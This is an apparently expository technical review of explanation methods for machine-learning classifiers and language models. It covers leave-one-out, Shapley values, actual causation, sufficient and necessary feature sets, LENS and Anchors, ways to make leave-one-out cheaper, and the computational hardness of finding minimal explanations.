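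Two words can be added in only two orders. When "superb" comes first, its effect is its leave-one-in score, and when it comes second, its effect is its LOO score. Its Shapley value is the average of these two scores, which is (1 + 0)/2 in the either-word classifier and (0 + 1)/2 in the both-words classifier. Both equal 1/2, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two classifiers.

No other formula with the same guarantees could do better. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) lists the axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value, and two of them are enough to determine the scores here. The scores must add up to the total effect, and interchangeable features must get equal scores. In both classifiers the total effect is 1 and the two words are interchangeable, so each word must get 1/2.

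Together, the LOO and leave-one-in scores do distinguish the two classifiers. An LOO score below the leave-one-in score indicates redundancy, because the word matters less when the other is present. A higher LOO score indicates that the words work together. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) develops a similar idea for regression models. The method looks for other features that lower or raise a feature's LOO score when added to the model, and splits the feature's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

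Shapley values don't fall to zero when features are interchangeable, but they do shrink as substitutes multiply. If any one of *m* interchangeable words is enough, each gets 1/*m* of the credit. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) tested this on malware detectors by adding exact copies of each feature the models used. In LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the original features lost about half their SHAP credit to the copies, consistent with the formula. In XGBoost, a similar classifier, the results were erratic as the number of copies varied, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining some. A low SHAP score can therefore mean either that a feature is weak or that it is strong but has several substitutes.

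With three features, even LOO and leave-one-in together can miss a feature's effect. An example is the threshold model from earlier sections (weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, threshold 0.5), with features masked by setting them to 0. At (1, 1, 1), masking *b* changes nothing because *a* and *c* together still reach the threshold. Keeping only *b* isn't enough for class 1. So *b* gets 0 on both tests, just like a feature the model doesn't use. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because *b* changes the class in one of the six orders, *a* then *b* then *c*. (The value was 1/12 earlier, when the missing features varied at random.) Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary of a model's behaviour for this kind of reason, though they also warn that its complexity can make it hard for users to interpret.

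### Halpern's actual cause

Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the but-for test fails when an outcome has a backup cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes it. Either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause.

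Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition in 2001. It lets us set some other variables to new values before applying the but-for test. If we suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is an actual cause, and the match is one by the same argument. The definition also requires that the lightning would still produce the fire in the supposed situation.

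This recovers the redundant words in the either-word classifier. Once "moving" is deleted, the prediction depends on "superb". The same step gave *b* its α of 1 in the framework of Mothilal and colleagues.

Because the definition lets us change other variables, it can also identify causes that seem wrong. In one of Halpern's examples, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights up when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The definition counts A as a cause even though it seems irrelevant, since after we move B to 1, the lamp stays on only because A matches B. A classifier that responded to matching values in a table would raise the same problem.

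Halpern's 2015 version therefore allows us to hold other variables at their actual values but not to give them new ones. Switch A is then no longer a cause. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning are each part of a single cause, but neither is a cause by itself. If the fire had required both, each would be a cause by itself. This version thus distinguishes the either-word case from the both-words case. Halpern considers this an advantage, but grants that some people may prefer to call the match and the lightning separate causes.

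When we test a classifier from outside, we set each feature directly, so changing one feature with LOO leaves the others at their actual values. Under the 2015 definition, a cause of a prediction is a minimal set of features that alters the prediction when they are changed together, and LOO finds only the causes that consist of a single feature.

Legal scholars use another test for backup causes, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. In the threshold model, *b* passes because *a* and *b* together are sufficient and *a* alone is not. A feature that the model doesn't use always fails, because any sufficient set that includes it stays sufficient without it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples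 Halpern and Pearl considered.

### Sets that secure a prediction and sets that change it

Both approaches lead from single features to two kinds of feature sets. A minimal sufficient reason guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Changing the values in a minimal flipping set, like the irreducible sets of words described earlier, can change the prediction while the other features keep their values. Logicians call these abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

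| Case | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word classifier | {superb}, {moving} | {superb, moving} |
| Both-words classifier | {superb, moving} | {superb}, {moving} |
| Threshold model at (1, 1, 1) | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} | {*a*}, {*b*, *c*} |

Every set in the middle column shares at least one feature with every set in the same row of the right-hand column. If a sufficient reason and a flipping set had no feature in common, we could change the flipping set and leave the sufficient reason untouched, and the prediction would have to change and stay the same at once. This also means we can work out either column from the other. For example, taking one feature from each sufficient reason in the threshold model, and dropping any that aren't needed, gives the flipping set {*a*} or {*b*, *c*}. Bharti and colleagues attribute the general result to Ignatiev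 and colleagues.

A feature that changes the prediction when it alone is masked must therefore belong to every sufficient reason. A feature with an LOO score of zero may belong to some of them, as *b* does, or to none. Li and colleagues look for flipping sets when they search for the fewest words to remove to change the prediction.

Masking all other features can't establish that the remaining set is a sufficient reason, as Kelly and Chockler found in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025). In one photograph of a ladybug, a small group of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug" when they masked everything else. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

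Kelly and Chockler look instead for a group of pixels that produces the label on its own and changes it when masked. Their program ranks the pixels by estimated influence. It then adds them to a blank image in that order while masking the same pixels in the original, and stops when both conditions hold. In a picture of a washbasin, which the network recognized with a confidence of 0.6, the smallest sufficient group gave a confidence of only 0.04. With a thousand classes, even a value that low can be the highest, so sufficiency alone can be a weak condition. The group that met both conditions gave a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat".

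The label the network gives after masking can also be informative. Masking the decisive pixels in a picture of a colobus monkey, mostly around its muzzle, led the network to label it as a guenon, another kind of monkey. Those pixels had determined the kind of monkey, but other parts of the picture were enough to identify it as a monkey.

### Anchors and LENS

A strict sufficient reason often has to include many features to rule out every exception. Most practical methods require only a high probability that the prediction stays the same. The best known is Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018. It looks for a set of conditions, such as the presence of certain words, under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability while the other features vary at random. Among the sets that meet this threshold, it looks for the one that applies to the most inputs.

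Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, object that the random variations may look nothing like real data, so they draw the missing features from a model of the data. They also object to recording only whether the class stays the same, because a doctor would care whether the probability of cancer was just over the threshold or 0.99. They therefore choose the set of features, up to a size limit, that gives the highest average output, *E*. If the threshold is *T* and the output can't exceed *U* with those features fixed, the class is also guaranteed to stay the same with a probability of at least (*E* − *T*)/(*U* − *T*). For instance, an average of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 guarantees a probability of at least 0.6.

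LENS, the algorithm of Watson and colleagues, returns all the minimal sets that pass instead of just one:

1. Choose a reference distribution, a sufficiency threshold τ and an order of preference, such as smaller sets before larger ones.
2. Draw a sample of altered inputs from the reference distribution.
3. Go through the possible sets in order of preference, skipping any set that contains one already on the list.
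4. Estimate each remaining set's sufficiency, measured as precision on the altered inputs, and add the set to the list if this is at least τ.
5. Report the cumulative necessity of the whole list, measured as recall.

In the threshold model, with all eight inputs equally likely and τ = 0.9, the list consists of {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Lowering τ to 0.7 adds *a*, whose sufficiency is 0.75, and removes both pairs because they contain *a*. The choice of τ therefore determines whether *b* appears in the explanation.

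Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors on 100 inputs from the German credit dataset, with a threshold of 0.9. LENS met the threshold on all 100, while Anchors missed it on 14%. LENS lists only sets that meet the threshold, so its result mainly confirms that it works as designed. Anchors' failure rate is not far above the 10% that its default settings allow for its guarantee.

They also compared the features that SHAP ranked highest with the best LENS set of the same size, from one feature to nine. The LENS sets were more sufficient at every size, for both credit applicants and spam emails. This is again expected, because LENS checks every set, but it shows that the features with the highest individual scores don't always form the best set.

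A neural network wrongly classified the short film review "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for that prediction, and that replacing any one of them made it negative. This extends the both-words case to three words. The test used "plate" as the replacement because the usual token for an unknown word already led the network to predict "positive".

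The other review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", got a negative prediction. LENS listed "choose" and "even" as each sufficient on its own, while Anchors listed six of the seven words. Replacing "choose" also made the prediction positive, although "even" was still there. So "even" doesn't guarantee a negative prediction in every context, and the network has the same kind of inconsistency as the one that changed a prediction from ladybug to newt.

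The main limitation of LENS, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it has to go through all possible sets of features. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty sets, and 30 have more than a billion. They inspected only sentences of up to ten words, and they say LENS can't handle images without substantial data preparation. They also argue that the limit does little harm, since people can't use explanations with dozens of parts. For spam, they reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. That makes the search feasible, but an explanation that names the subject line doesn't show which word in it mattered.

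### Looking for both properties at once

Bharti and colleagues search for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. Let *f*(*S*) be the average output when the features in *S* keep their values and the rest come from a reference distribution. They define two gaps:

sufficiency gap = |*f*(all features) − *f*(*S*)|

necessity gap = |*f*(all features except *S*) − *f*(no features)|.

A small necessity gap means that without *S* the model does no better than with no information. This differs from the usual definition of necessity, because the class may or may not change. The method then looks for the set of limited size that minimizes

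*w* × sufficiency gap + (1 − *w*) × necessity gap,

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1.

In the either-word classifier, "superb" alone has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1. In the both-words classifier, its sufficiency gap is 1 and its necessity gap is 0. The two words together have gaps of 0 in both classifiers, so the combined objective selects both words for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. It finds every word that the classifiers use, but like the Shapley value, it gives the same result for both classifiers. Solving for sufficiency and necessity separately distinguishes them, because one word is enough for sufficiency only in the either-word classifier and for necessity only in the both-words classifier.

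The resemblance to Shapley values is no accident. Bharti and colleagues treat *S* as one player in a game and all the other features as a second player, and define a player's value as minus its sufficiency gap. With equal weights, the Shapley value of *S* is at least

|*f*(all features) − *f*(no features)| − combined gap.

Minimizing the combined gap therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of the Shapley value for the whole set.

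Their experiment on brain scans includes a real either-word case. They explained 20 scans in which a network had detected bleeding. The sufficient sets covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because some of the evidence was enough for the network to detect bleeding. The necessary sets included at least part of every area. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other areas. In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the output to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. That is still above 0.5, so the set was necessary only in the sense of the gap defined above.

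They also studied 100 photographs of smiling people, using an image generator to fill in the masked parts. The sufficient sets contained only the mouth. When they masked the mouth, the generator usually drew another smile, because the eyes and dimples suggested one. The necessary sets therefore also included the eyes and dimples, and with these masked too, about half the generated faces had no smile. This result doesn't show that the classifier itself uses the eyes, because they may matter only by affecting the mouth that the generator draws.

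On the brain scans, none of the four existing explanation methods compared, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, found small necessary sets, although many found sufficient ones.

*Beyond Sufficiency* adds necessity to explanations of time series. Its method, TimePNS, first learns a mask that keeps enough of the signal to preserve the prediction. It also learns a simplified model of the hidden factors behind the signal. It then changes one factor at a time, lets the change affect later values, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. TimePNS uses these drops to refine the mask to favor the parts of the signal that the prediction depends on.

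On three artificial datasets where the relevant parts are known, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect explanation, was:

| Dataset | TimePNS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.688 |
| LowVar | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.832 |

On a separate measure of how much relevant signal each method recovered, at least one other method beat TimePNS on each dataset. An example from an epilepsy dataset makes a clearer case for testing necessity. TimePNS and two earlier methods, TimeX and TimeX++, each selected half of the signal, and each selected half preserved the prediction on its own. Removing TimeX's half lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half was sufficient too. Confidence fell by 0.514 when TimeX++'s half was removed and by 0.740 when TimePNS's was.

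A necessity test can also remove too many features. *Beyond Sufficiency* describes a heart recording in which either of two patterns is enough for a diagnosis of a heart attack, but only one of them is necessary. That can happen only if the rest of the recording counts against the diagnosis once the necessary pattern is gone. If either pattern were enough regardless of the rest of the recording, neither would be necessary, and a filter that tested them one at a time would discard both.

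Bassan and colleagues train networks to select a sufficient set of features along with each prediction, so no separate search is needed. During training, each input goes through the network a second time with the unselected features masked. The loss penalizes wrong classifications, predictions that change on the second pass, and selecting many features.

For ImageNet photographs, the selected sets averaged 0.46% of the pixels, compared with 20% for Anchors. When an attacker made small changes to the other pixels, the prediction stayed the same for 81% of images with these networks and 89% with Anchors. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and by less than 1% on the two language tasks. In one of those tasks, deciding how two sentences relate, the words selected by the new networks preserved the prediction in 96% of cases when mask tokens replaced the rest. The figure for Anchors was 40%, but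 it selected only 10% of the words, compared with 39% for the new networks.

The penalty for size can hide redundant features. If either "superb" or "moving" is enough for the prediction, selecting both incurs a larger penalty than selecting one, which pushes the network to leave one out. Its explanation would be sufficient, but it wouldn't show that the other word was also enough on its own.

### When one feature is the right question

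Sometimes the question is about a single change. If a job applicant wants to know whether she would have got an interview had the form said "male", changing that one entry answers her question. If the decision changes, the entry was a but-for cause. But the classifier could still be using her sex if the decision stays the same, because her first name may carry the same information. Changing both entries together would test that.

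LOO also shows whether a feature is redundant. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction and still add nothing once the other features are available. If a hospital wants to stop doing a blood test, it should check whether predictions change without the result, even if the test has a high Shapley value. But it would have to repeat the check after dropping each test, because two tests that can replace each other will both have LOO scores of zero even though the hospital still needs one of them.

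## How much does leave-one-out cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

The cost of an explanation depends mainly on how often the model has to run. Researchers call one run on one input a forward pass. Tests that look for substitutes or combinations take many more of them than LOO. For a text of 300 words, the counts are:

| Method | Forward passes | For 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | *n* + 1 | 301 |
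| LOO with 10 replacements per word | 10*n* + 1 | 3,001 |
| Every pair of words | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 44,850 |
| Every subset of words | 2ⁿ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ten replacements per word is few compared with the roughly 100 edits per word that Balkır and colleagues used to estimate necessity and sufficiency. At 100 edits per word, this text would need 30,000 passes.

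With LIME, the user chooses the number of samples, which doesn't grow with the length of the text. With 1,000 samples, LIME needs about 90 times as many model runs as LOO for a ten-word sentence, but only a third as many for a 3,000-word text. However, LIME estimates a weight for every word from those samples, so the weights become less precise as the text gets longer, whereas LOO measures each word's effect directly.

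### Tokens, model size and waiting time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a pass over a longer text takes more computation. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) estimate that one pass takes 2*PT* arithmetic operations, where *P* is the number of parameters in the model and *T* is the number of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, LOO runs the full text once and then 1,000 versions of 999 tokens each, for a total of one million tokens. In general, LOO on a text of *n* tokens processes *n*² tokens, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation.

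Model size affects the amount of computation just as much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that LOO takes 64 times as much computation for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as for BERT, and 636 times as much for one with 70 billion. These figures match the ratios of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters to BERT's 110 million, so they are rough estimates, not measurements. They think LOO may take too much computation to run on every prediction in daily use, but consider it suitable for checks before deployment and for audits of selected cases.

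The altered texts in LOO don't depend on one another's results, so a graphics processor can shorten the wait by running many of them in a batch. In batches of 32, the 301 passes take ten rounds. Batching doesn't reduce the total computation or what a service that charges by the token will bill. It also helps less with methods where each input depends on the previous result. Input reduction, for example, rescores the remaining words after every removal, so its rounds must run in sequence.

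### Reusing the unchanged beginning

Most large language models work from left to right, so the internal values they compute for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If we delete "superb" from the end of "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the values for the first seven words stay the same, so the program can store and reuse them. This is called key-value caching. If we delete the opening "The" instead, the model has to process all seven remaining words again. Over the eight deletions, the model processes 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 28 words instead of 56. For the text of 1,000 tokens, it processes 499,500 tokens instead of 999,000.

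In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, not 2. Caching changed the scores only by small rounding errors, so they recommend always using it. It saves computation only on what comes before the deleted word, so the model must reprocess any instruction placed after the text, such as a request to name the class, for each deletion.

Caching doesn't work for BERT, an encoder that uses the words on both sides of each word. After the first layer, BERT's internal values for "The" already depend on "superb" at the other end of the sentence. Deleting "superb" changes the values for every other word, so the model has to process the whole sentence again.

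### Larger pieces and smaller models

Caching at best halves the work. Testing fewer pieces of text or using a smaller model saves more, but changes the scores. Liu and colleagues tested such shortcuts on question answering, where a language model answers a question using supplied documents. Their score for a passage is the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer when they remove that passage. The same procedure works for a language model that classifies text, with the class label as the answer.

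The simplest shortcut is to remove whole sentences. If the text of 1,000 tokens has 40 sentences of equal length, LOO needs only 40 deletions, and the model processes 39,000 tokens in total. We no longer learn which word in a sentence mattered, but if "superb" and "moving" are in the same sentence and either is enough for a positive prediction, removing the sentence reveals an effect that word-by-word LOO would miss.

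A hierarchical search removes even larger pieces first. Suppose the 40 sentences form ten paragraphs. We remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, discard the rest, and then remove the eight remaining sentences one at a time. This takes 10 passes of 900 tokens and 8 passes of 175, or 10,400 tokens in total. Testing all 40 sentences one at a time would take 3.75 times as many.

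The search can miss important sentences when one sentence in a paragraph strongly supports the prediction and another strongly opposes it. Their effects may cancel, so the paragraph gets a low score and the search never tests either sentence separately. The final scores also come from a shortened text. If two paragraphs contain the same fact and the search discards one, the fact will look necessary in the other, although ordinary LOO would give it a score of zero.

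Another shortcut is to run LOO on a smaller model from the same family, known as a proxy. The proxy assigns a probability to the large model's answer with and without each passage, so it doesn't have to write an answer itself. But the scores describe the proxy, so they won't reveal a fault that only the large model has. To reduce this risk, we can use the proxy to choose the most promising passages and then score those with the large model.

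Liu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset:

| Shortcut | Speed-up in theory | What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical search | up to about 4 times, with 4 sentences per paragraph | a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores | 0.97 |
| Proxy with 8 billion parameters | 9 times | the proxy's scores and the large model's | 0.94 |
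| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 70 times | the proxy's scores and the large model's | 0.88 |

These correlations are high, but they cover all the passages, most of which have little effect on the answer. For their main test, Liu and colleagues therefore computed exact LOO scores for about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They used a statistical test to pick out the passages with unusually high scores, then checked how near the top the faster methods ranked them.

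The fastest combinations of caching, hierarchical search and proxies were more than 300 times as fast as exact LOO and still ranked the important passages better than earlier methods did. They took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write its answer. This is possible because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can score a finished answer in a single pass.

One exception was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which adding up the attention each passage received worked surprisingly well. Proxies from a different family also worked less well than proxies from the same family.

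On HotpotQA, where people marked the important passages, a 300-fold speed-up reduced the match with the human marks by only 10% compared with exact LOO. Liu and colleagues report that the fast methods stayed closer to the human marks than to the large model's own scores. Someone who only wants to find the relevant passages therefore loses little by using them, but there is more reason to compute exact scores when looking for a fault in a particular model, at least for the passages that the fast method ranks highest.

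### Gradients and fitted approximations

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every word at once, however long the text is. But deleting a word is not a slight change. Take the logistic regression from earlier, in which "superb" and "moving" each add 4 to the log-odds. The gradient's estimate of the drop in probability when one word disappears is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original probability:

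| Classifier | Probability with both words | Gradient's estimate | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Both words are needed | 0.881 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The estimate is too low in both cases, and it is worst where the classifier is most confident. It would be exact in log-odds, but only because this classifier is additive. Gradients also require access to the model's internals, so a customer of an online service can't compute them.

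The size of the gradient can still give a useful ranking of features. It did about as well as LOO in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test with realistic replacements, but in Liu and colleagues' test it was less faithful to the exact LOO scores than shortcuts that need similar compute.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) applies an approach like LIME's to passages, but its linear model sets most weights to zero. This suits long documents, because usually only a few passages matter. ContextCite can then use far fewer runs than there are passages, but it may give a passage with a small effect a weight of zero.

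Liu and colleagues found that their shortcuts could match ContextCite's accuracy with several orders of magnitude less computation. However, they defined accuracy as agreement with LOO scores, which ContextCite doesn't measure directly. ContextCite removes many passages at once, so it can assign nonzero scores to two passages that contain the same fact, while LOO gives both zero. The comparison is fair for someone who wants LOO scores, but it doesn't show which method gives better explanations.

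Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose the sets less randomly. Their program updates its estimate of each passage's importance as results come in and uses these estimates to choose which passages to test together next. It needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods to produce explanations of equal or better quality. Later runs depend on earlier results, so waiting for those results may offset some of the time saved.

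### Estimating all the scores from a fixed number of runs

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee of how far its scores might be from the exact ones. A result from November 2026 provides one, under an assumption about the model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that an algorithm can estimate all *n* LOO values with an error proportional to ε, using on the order of

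√(log(1/ε)) / ε

evaluations of the model. The length of the text does not appear in this formula.

The algorithm gives every token a dial, *w*ᵢ. At 0 the token is fully present, at 1 it is absent, and in between it has less influence on the other tokens. The output φ is then a smooth function of the dials, and we can write it as a Taylor series around the original text:

φ(*w*) = φ(0) + Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ + higher-order terms.

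Removing token *i* means setting its dial to 1 and leaving the others at 0, which gives φ(0) + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢᵢ plus higher-order terms. One gradient computation gives all the *a*ᵢ. The *b*ᵢᵢ are harder to compute because they lie on the diagonal of a table with *n*² entries.

Random numbers make it possible to estimate the whole diagonal at once. Suppose there are two tokens and the table is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
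|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 2 |

We choose a random sign for each token, multiply the table by the list of signs, and then multiply each result by its own token's sign. For a table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the signs (+1, +1) give (4, 3). The signs (+1, −1) give (2, −1), which becomes (2, 1) after the second multiplication. Averaging the two results gives (3, 2), the table's diagonal, because the off-diagonal entries cancel out. Software can compute the product of the table and the signs directly from the model, without computing the table first. Liaw and colleagues call each such computation a sketch, and they use random complex numbers instead of signs so that the method also works for higher-order terms.

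The number of sketches can stay fixed only if the model is stable. Liaw and colleagues measure the size of the terms of order *r* by the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Their guarantee requires this size to be at most α/4ʳ, where α does not grow with the length of the text. The terms then shrink so quickly that the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders. Stability also limits the total noise in the estimates, so only a limited number of tokens can have very unreliable estimates. The algorithm uses the sketches to identify those tokens and runs ordinary LOO on them.

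For ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm of 1/ε is 4.61 and its square root is 2.15, so the formula gives about 215 evaluations. An earlier sketching method, adapted to this problem, would need on the order of log(*n*)/ε² evaluations, or about 69,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

These numbers omit large constant factors. With the settings in the proof, a 99% chance of success at ε = 0.01 takes more than 110,000 evaluations, most of them sketches, which take more compute than a forward pass. For any text with fewer tokens than that, the algorithm runs LOO. The settings may be far more cautious than necessary, but for now the guarantee saves no compute on texts of ordinary length.

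The size of the error also depends on α. For a classifier that needs both "superb" and "moving", with the output (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂), α is about 11, so the guarantee at ε = 0.01 is an error of at most 0.11, not 0.01.

Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method that learns about the model only through its outputs and derivatives can reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions that have only second-order terms, with random coefficients. Estimating the LOO values of such a function means estimating the diagonal of a random table, and each query gives only a little information about that diagonal. A method that examined the model's inner structure might need fewer queries.

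They tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B by asking what color a coating turns when heated. The answer was in one of 12 short passages, and removing that passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answer far more than removing any other. They computed that passage's effect exactly and used eight sketches to estimate the effects of the other 11, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimates varied less than those from the earlier sketching method, and the coefficients shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires.

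Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that plain LOO may be faster for 12 passages. The experiment is also weak evidence for stability, because the measured coefficients exclude the passage that contains the answer, where strong effects are most likely. A single short prompt also can't show whether α stays the same as texts get longer, which is the part of the assumption that removes *n* from the formula.

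The dials work by reducing attention, which not every model allows. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that some Qwen models have linear-attention layers, which have no attention weights to block, so a token hidden this way would still influence the output.

### Training a model to predict the effect of a removal

*Jevidence* also describes a way to do most of the computation in advance. It trains a predictor to estimate LOO scores from a model's attention. An ordinary run already produces the attention values, so explaining a new input takes one pass instead of *n* + 1. The models being explained output a probability for each option without writing an answer, much as a classifier does.

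Such predictors don't always transfer well between models. AT2, an existing predictor, learns from random masking instead of LOO scores. In its published form, it ranked a correct piece of evidence first for only 28% to 43% of questions on four models with the Gemma architecture.

A language model can also learn to describe such effects in words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. In about half of the examples it did. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be:

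| Model making the prediction | Fully correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model's output indicated that the hint had an effect in only 8.6% of cases. Training made a large difference, and a copy of the model learned more than a different model of the same size. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings.

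The experiment doesn't yet reduce the computation LOO needs. Asking the trained copy about one hint takes at least one run. Removing the hint and looking at the answer also takes at least one run, and this test is always right. The method would save work if asking the trained copy once could produce a reliable list of all the important words. The experiment didn't test that, since it removed only hints in a fixed form at the end of the question. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

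### Why sets are harder than single features

Faster passes don't help much with a search through 2³⁰⁰ subsets, so it matters whether a program can find the right subset without trying every one. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an NP-hard problem, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most experts doubt.

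Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, surveyed what is known for different classifiers, as did Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For yes-or-no features, the results for a single prediction are:

| Classifier | Smallest set that can change the prediction | Smallest set that guarantees it |
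|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | easy | easy |
| Decision tree | easy | hard |
| Nearest neighbors | hard | hard |
| Many trees combined | hard | hard |
| Neural network | hard | harder still |

Linear classifiers are easier because we can sort the weights instead of searching. In the threshold model with weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, we change the prediction for (1, 1, 1) by flipping the features with the largest weights first until the sum falls below 0.5. Flipping *a* is enough. To guarantee the prediction, we keep the features with the largest weights until those weights alone add up to at least 0.5, which takes *a* and *b*.

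In a decision tree, each path of questions ends in a prediction, so a program can go through the paths that end in another class and count how many features would have to change to follow each one. This shortcut fails when many trees vote, because a change has to flip enough of their votes at once. For a neural network, even checking that a set of features guarantees the prediction is hard, because it means ruling out exceptions among all the combinations of values the other features could take. Finding the smallest such set is even harder.

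To find an irreducible set instead of the smallest one, we start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) notes that adding features to a set that guarantees the prediction can't undo the guarantee. So if we can't drop any single feature, we can't drop several together either. Each check is easy for a decision tree, so the whole procedure is easy too.

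The reasoning fails if we require only a high probability that the prediction stays the same. The threshold model puts the input (1, 0, 1) in class 1. If we keep *a* = 1 and let the other features vary at random, the class stays the same in 3/4 of cases. If we also keep *b* = 0, this falls to 1/2. Keeping more features can therefore make the prediction less likely to stay the same, so dropping features one at a time may stop too early. With a probability threshold, finding even an irreducible set is NP-hard for decision trees.

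Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that the difficulty disappears if the set only has to preserve predictions on average over a fixed dataset. Keeping more features then never lowers the average, so dropping them one at a time always ends with an irreducible set, even for a neural network. A bank could use this to learn which columns its model relies on in general, but not to explain the decision about one applicant.

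Even approximate answers are hard to compute for individual predictions. For neural networks and combinations of trees, Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size, unless P = NP. Artelt and colleagues proved a similar result for counterfactuals, scored by the output's distance from the requested value plus a penalty for the changes. For neural networks with a single hidden layer, combinations of trees and nearest-neighbor models, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best. These models can encode logic puzzles, so a program that always found a good counterfactual could also solve the puzzles.

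These results concern the worst case. A search program may still find small sets for the inputs people care about, and Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for useful counterfactuals instead of the best ones. The theorems also assume features with a limited number of values, and much less is known about continuous features.

LOO avoids the difficulty because it tests a fixed list of altered inputs, one per feature, instead of searching. The work therefore stays manageable for any classifier that runs quickly. Testing all sets of a fixed size is also easy in the formal sense, but the number of sets grows quickly with that size. A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and 4,455,100 triples. The problem becomes hard when the set can be of any size.

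Strict sufficiency is hard to check even for one feature. If there are 300 yes-or-no features, the other 299 have 2²⁹⁹ combinations of values. A random sample of 1,000 combinations is enough to estimate how often the feature preserves the prediction, usually to within about three percentage points, however many features there are. But even if the prediction stays the same in all 1,000, there may be an exception among the rest.
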